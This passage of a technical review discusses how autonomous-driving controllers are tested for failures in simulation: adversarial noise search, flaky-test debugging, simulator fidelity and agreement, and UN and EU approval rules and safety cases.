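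Warner and colleagues looked for common noise patterns in 300 AST collisions using principal component analysis, which describes many sequences as combinations of a few typical shapes. The sideways errors followed one consistent pattern. The errors along the road varied more and formed three groups, and three components explained only 40% of their variation. The largest contributions came just before the collision. A crash required a leftward shift in the perceived position, but the agent often added an unnecessary rightward shift first. The researchers rebuilt typical noise sequences from the three groups and applied them again, which caused failures in every scenario tested.

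Errors along the road vary more among the collisions than sideways errors do, which has been taken to mean that they affect the outcome more. But sideways errors could matter more and still vary less, if every collision needs nearly the same leftward shift. Changing one kind of error while holding the other fixed would show which has the larger effect.

The main caveat is that Warner and colleagues assumed their noise model rather than measuring it. They treat it as an upper limit and argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. They acknowledge that the model's accuracy limits how far the patterns generalise, and that they have not explored the gap between simulation and reality.

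A weakness of the upper-limit argument is that it concerns only the size of the errors. The model draws a new error at each step, which makes a leftward shift lasting 100 steps almost impossible. A real sensor with a constant bias could therefore meet the size limit and still cause these collisions more often than the model predicts.

Both search methods need only the planner's inputs and the outcome of each run, so they should work equally well on a controller trained by reinforcement learning. But the noise patterns are specific to this planner, and a learned controller could have quite different ones.

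### Searches for failures of reinforcement-learned controllers

A controller trained by reinforcement learning fails many times during training, which gives testers extra information. INDAGO, a method for testing reinforcement-learned agents, trains a second network on those failures to predict which starting configurations will make the finished controller fail. It then searches for configurations with a high predicted risk. According to *FairTest* (2026), INDAGO detects 50% more failures than the previous best method.

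Such a gain can be misleading. *DreamTest* (2026) identifies two problems with the usual evaluation. A configuration that made an early version of the controller fail may be easy for the final version, which makes its label out of date. And a search that starts from recorded failures may only reproduce them. *DreamTest* therefore reruns the configurations with the final controller and counts only new failures. Its own predictor is a learned model of the environment that simulates how a run would continue. With this predictor, the search found more new failures on average across three benchmarks.

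*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) takes a simpler approach for controllers that rarely fail. It prioritizes harder tasks but spreads the tests evenly. According to *FairTest*, finding a failure this way takes half as much effort as random testing. DeepCollision, a method reviewed in *Gimitest* (2026), trains a reinforcement-learning agent to change the environment during the test.

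All these methods count failures found within a fixed budget. The counts are useful for comparing searches, but the searches do not draw their runs from D, so a controller with 40 discovered failures is not necessarily more dangerous than one with 20.

### When a discovered failure does not recur

A search in a nondeterministic simulator can find failures that are partly due to chance. Suppose it tries 1,000 disturbance sequences, and each has a 1% chance of ending in a collision because of thread order. The search will find about ten failures, and each will recur in only 1% of reruns. Before an engineer spends time on a failure, the tester should rerun it to estimate p(x), its chance of recurring.

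A failure with a low p(x) can still be important, but it is difficult to debug. Engineers often shorten a failing test by delta debugging, which repeatedly removes part of the test and checks whether it still fails. If the same test can pass on one run and fail on another, a single passing run may lead them to put back a part that had nothing to do with the failure.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) replaces the single check with a statistical one. The method first runs the original test repeatedly, groups similar failures and selects the most common group. It discards everything after the failure, then starts the test from a point halfway along what remains. It runs this shortened test 30 times. If the selected failure occurs about as often as in the original, or more often, and the failures have similar characteristics,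 the method shortens the test again. Otherwise it restores part of what it removed.

Running each candidate thirty times, at five minutes per run, takes two and a half hours. A faster version runs most candidates once and repeats the runs only when the failure does not appear or when a final result needs confirming.

Valle and colleagues tested the procedure on an elevator system and on a small rover that uses a camera and a neural network to follow a circuit. The rover ran in Gazebo, where image processing and message delays vary between runs. In both systems, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the original tests did. For the rover, the faster version reached a median reproduction rate of 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third.

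Their explanation is that a shorter run has less time to diverge. If each second has a 2% chance of a deviation that prevents the failure, a failure after 60 seconds recurs in 30% of reruns, while a test that starts ten seconds before the failure reproduces it in 82% of reruns. Selection may add to the effect, because the procedure rejects shortened tests that fail less often.

In the second statistical check, Valle and colleagues accept two sets of failures as similar when they find no statistically significant difference between them. This is weak evidence if the shortened test failed only a few times, because there may be too little data to detect a difference. An engineer should still compare the traces to confirm that the car makes the same mistake.

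Neither system was a driving controller trained by reinforcement learning, but the procedure needs only repeated runs and a way to start the simulation partway through. If the controller has memory, the tester also has to restore its internal state, as in the replay of single decisions. The shortened test starts from a state that already leads towards the failure, so its reproduction rate should not be used as the failure rate of the original test. In the example, the original test's failure rate is 30%, while the shortened test's 82% determines how many reruns are needed to check a repair.

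## Whether simulated results carry over, and what approval rules ask

A collision or a safe turn that recurs in every simulated run may still not occur on the road. More runs narrow the confidence interval around the simulated result, but they don't correct errors in the simulator. Suppose a simulated car clears the oncoming lane in 4.0 seconds, but the real car responds more slowly to the accelerator and needs 4.4. If the oncoming car is 4.2 seconds away, the simulated car turns safely every time, while the real one is still in the lane when the oncoming car arrives.

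### What has to match the road

A tester has to compare the simulation with measurements from real driving, separately for each part that could be wrong:

| Part of the simulation | What to compare it with | Example of a hidden error |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor model | Logged sensor data, including missed objects and how long errors last | Simulated errors change at every step, while real ones persist |
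| Vehicle dynamics | The real car's response to the same steering, throttle and brake commands | The simulated car crosses the lane 0.4 s too fast |
| Traffic behaviour | Recorded reactions to cars that merge or pull out | Simulated followers always brake in time |
| Distribution of conditions | How often rain, darkness and dense traffic occur where the car will drive | The simulation has too few busy junctions |

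The last row matters even if the other three parts are perfect. The controller in the earlier example fails in 1% of left turns in thin traffic and 8% in dense traffic. If a tenth of the simulated turns are in dense traffic, the overall failure rate is 1.7%. If the true share is half, the rate is 4.5%. A tester who recorded the two rates separately can reweight them to correct the overall rate without new runs, but reweighting cannot account for a condition that the simulation never included.

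In closed loop, the controller reacts to all the errors together, so checking each part alone is not enough. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, point out that open-loop tests of a vehicle model cannot predict its closed-loop behaviour, so they compared complete simulated laps with a real one.

### One race lap against its simulation

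The Technical University of Munich's driverless race car drove the real lap at Monza in 2023, at up to 267 km/h. It used a hand-written model predictive controller. Sagmeister and colleagues ran the car's original control software in simulation, gave it the recorded target path and measured how far the simulated car strayed from that path. They used the largest deviation on the lap rather than the average, which is a poor measure of control here because the controller leaves the planned path by design when there is room.

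Before changing anything, they repeated the same simulated lap 30 times with artificial sensor noise and 30 times without. Leaving out the noise reduced the standard deviation of the results by a factor of 2.8, so about 13% of the variance remained.

Sagmeister and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to two causes, which they did not test separately. The driving software consists of several programs that run without waiting for one another, so changes in computing time affect the results. The numerical solver that calculates the controller's commands is also nondeterministic. A trained network that outputs commands directly has no such solver, but the same timing differences would still affect it in software of this kind.

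The most detailed vehicle model has 35 state variables and covers each wheel's suspension, the tyres, the aerodynamics and the delays in the actuators. Sagmeister and colleagues simplified it in several ways and ran 30 laps with each version:

| Vehicle model | Average error in predicting the largest deviation |
|---|---|
| Full model | about 0.1 m |
| Actuators respond perfectly and at once | about 0.1 m |
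| No shift of load between the wheels | about 0.2 m |
| One wheel per axle (single-track model) | 0.3–0.4 m |
| Tyre force proportional to slip (linear tyres) | 0.3–0.4 m |

An error of 0.3 to 0.4 metres is more than 40% of the real car's largest deviation. The direction of the errors is more worrying than their size, because every version of the simulation except one with 10% less tyre grip tended to underestimate the real car's deviation, which made the controller look better than it was.

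A second measure compares the deviation around the whole lap. With d for the simulated deviation and d_real for the recorded one, it is

```
disparity = average over the lap of (d − d_real)² · |d_real|
```

The last factor gives more weight to places where the real car was far off its path. By this measure, the model with linear tyres was three times as far from the recording as the full model. However, the model that ignored the shift of load between the wheels had an average 9% lower than the full model's, so adding detail did not always improve accuracy.

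Sagmeister and colleagues then scaled the lap's speed up and down. They had no recordings at the other speeds, so they compared the simplified models with the full one. Near the limit of grip, reducing tyre grip by 10% had more than 18 times the effect of any simplification. At low accelerations it had the smallest effect of all, while ignoring actuator delay still made a difference. This suggests that, for a left turn at ordinary speeds, developers should measure how quickly the car responds to the accelerator before they refine the suspension model.

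The comparison uses only one real lap, so it is impossible to tell whether an error of 0.1 metres is larger than the real car's variation from lap to lap. Sagmeister and colleagues also fitted the unknown tyre and suspension values to recorded closed-loop driving and do not describe checking the fit on a separate lap, so the full model may be less accurate on another track.

The finding that vehicle models can make a controller look better than it is should extend to reinforcement learning, because any controller's performance depends on the vehicle it drives, but the size of the effect may differ. Sagmeister and colleagues chose a controller designed to tolerate errors in its model, and they expect that a less robust one could show larger differences between vehicle models. Sabaa and Emam's reinforcement-learned controller, for example, followed its path less accurately once the tyres could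 slip.

### The same road in three simulators

Recordings of real driving are expensive, and a developer may have none for a dangerous situation. Repeating a test in another simulator is a cheaper check, and it can change the result. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) reports that, on a 70-metre road with three bends, the same lane-keeping controller stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

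They tested three controllers that had learned by imitating a simple automatic driver. Their method searches for difficult roads in two simulators at once:

1. A program generates roads and runs the controller on each road in both simulators.
2. It records the car's greatest distance from the lane centre in each. More than 2.2 metres is a failure.
3. It keeps roads with large distances in both simulators, a small difference between the two and a shape unlike earlier roads.
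4. It alters these roads or exchanges parts between them, then repeats the process.
5. It reports only the roads that fail in both simulators.

Sorokin and colleagues then selected some of the failing roads and ran each five times in the third simulator. They counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all five runs. On average, 70% of the failures from the paired search were valid, compared with 47% of those from searches in a single simulator.

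Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison was set up. A failure found by a single-simulator search had to recur in two other simulators, while one found by the paired search had already occurred in two and had to recur only in the third. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure, and the advantage is less consistent there. For DAVE-2, the simplest controller, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair.

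The best pair of simulators also depended on the controller. When a failure occurred in both BeamNG and Donkey, it also occurred in Udacity 99% of the time for DAVE-2, but only about 26% of the time for TCP, which also uses a planned path. The 99% may overstate how well the simulators agree. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the others, which may be why it failed on roads that were difficult elsewhere.

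Agreement between simulators is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. For example, two simulators might each wrongly report a failure on 10% of the roads that the real car could handle. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of those roads. If the errors have a common cause, both could be wrong on as many as 10%. All three simulators in this study showed a sunny asphalt road on green grass, so none could reveal a problem with rain or other traffic. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three is a true defect of the controller, but they did not check this on a real road.

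Requiring two simulators to agree also discards real failures. If each simulator independently misses 20% of them, a rule that counts only failures found in both misses 36%. The rule is therefore useful for choosing which failures an engineer should study first, but a road where the car fails in only one simulator should not count as safe.

This caution applies especially to roads where simulators disagree. Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict disagreement and skipped roads where the predicted probability was above 0.7. On a map of road shapes, the predicted disagreements lay between the roads that passed and those that failed. Skipping them saves computing time but removes tests near the failure boundary, where a small modelling error can change the result.

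The controllers were trained on data from all three simulators and still behaved differently in each. A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually trains in only one, so it may depend on that simulator even more. Sisask and colleagues saw such dependence when they moved their controllers to CARLA.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In most countries outside North America, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The UN's forum for vehicle rules voted on 24 June 2026 for the first international regulation on fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). This is UN Regulation No. 185.

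Despite the vote, the regulation was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It enters into force on the day of adoption.

The forum also approved a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries with other certification systems. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, had asked for public comments on the draft, including on how it might relate to future domestic rules.

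The draft regulation described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* requires manufacturers to show that their validation methods, including simulation, track tests and road tests, are credible. They also have to submit a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. After approval, they have to report important incidents.

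These duties largely replace fixed test limits. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of the forum's documents).

Two proposals made during the drafting cover simulation in more detail. One would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain, meaning the simulator and the programs used with it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Under the other, from the European Commission, an assessor may use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims if the tests stay within what the toolchain can do (GlobalAutoRegs). The choice of scenarios would depend on the driving function, the conditions in which it may operate and the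 safety case.

Neither proposal, as summarised there, gives a number of reruns or a tolerance for differences between their results. If a simulator's reruns disagree, that should be documented as a limitation, but the manufacturer and the assessor would have to decide how much disagreement is acceptable. Participants in a separate UN workshop on virtual testing in May 2026 had yet to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and references to ISO standards, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

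### EU rules, ISO standards and the numbers they contain

The EU has allowed driverless vehicles in small series since 2022, with at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since March 2026, adds technical requirements for automated valet parking so that authorities can approve cars with this function in unlimited numbers.

The valet parking rules are more specific than the UN texts. The car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything that crosses or blocks its path. In one test, the tester places the smallest road user the car can detect in eight kinds of position, such as behind a curve or within a metre of the point where a ramp reaches a constant slope. The approval authority can add conditions and scenarios.

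The description of that test does not give the number of times it must be repeated. Requiring the car to avoid every collision is sensible, but passing once is weak evidence that it will. In the give-way test, another vehicle reaches the junction at about the same time as the car under test. Testing only one arrival time cannot show how the car's decision changes with the gap between the two arrivals.

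One provision concerns observation noise. If a brief positioning error makes the car appear to leave its permitted area, the car may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside, instead of ending the trip with a safety stop.

The 2022 regulation mentions 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion but leaves manufacturers to define their own. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without a technical fault, similarly requires developers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and prescribes no universal failure rate. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

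| Quantity | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Size of an EU small series | Fixed by regulation: 1,500 registrations per type a year |
| Top speed in EU valet parking | Manufacturer, up to the regulation's limit of 30 km/h |
| Safety distance and smallest detectable road user | Manufacturer |
| Pass/fail criteria in valet parking tests | Approval authority |
| Acceptable overall risk in the EU | Manufacturer, with 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour as an indication |

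### A fixed failure rate or a safety argument

If authorities fixed an acceptable failure rate before testing began, every manufacturer would have the same target. Authorities could base the rate on the record of human drivers, and a company could not relax it after a disappointing result.

Proving that a car meets the target is difficult. For a target of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, it would have to drive about 30 million hours without a fatality, or 1.5 billion kilometres at 50 km/h, to bring the 95% upper limit on its fatality rate down to the target. Simulation can supply the hours, but the estimated rate would still depend on how well the simulated conditions match those on the road. A car that is safe on most roads can also have a low average rate while regularly failing at one kind of junction.

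A safety argument can combine different kinds of evidence. For the left turn, a manufacturer might claim that the car never enters the oncoming lane when the gap is shorter than 4.5 seconds. It would use track tests to measure how long the real car takes to cross, sensor logs to find how large the errors in its distance estimates can be, and a simulated sweep of the gap to test what the controller does with such errors. Laying out the argument exposes missing evidence. If all the track tests took place on dry asphalt, for example, they support the claim only for dry roads.

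Its weakness is that the manufacturer writes the argument and selects the evidence. Without a fixed limit, two authorities could reach opposite decisions about the same car. Audits and confirmatory tests reduce this risk, as do incident reports, but only once the car is on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative said that her country's regulation would build on the UN draft with additional and more detailed provisions, so some authorities evidently want more than the common text provides. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

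Authorities could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum failure probability for the left turn and requiring a safety case that shows how the manufacturer estimated the controller's failure probability, including the distribution of conditions and the interval. The manufacturer would also have to allow for errors in the simulator. If track tests show that the real car takes up to 0.4 seconds longer to cross than the simulated one, the manufacturer could repeat the sweep with 0.4 seconds added to the crossing time. The controller should pass only if it still meets the limit with this addition.
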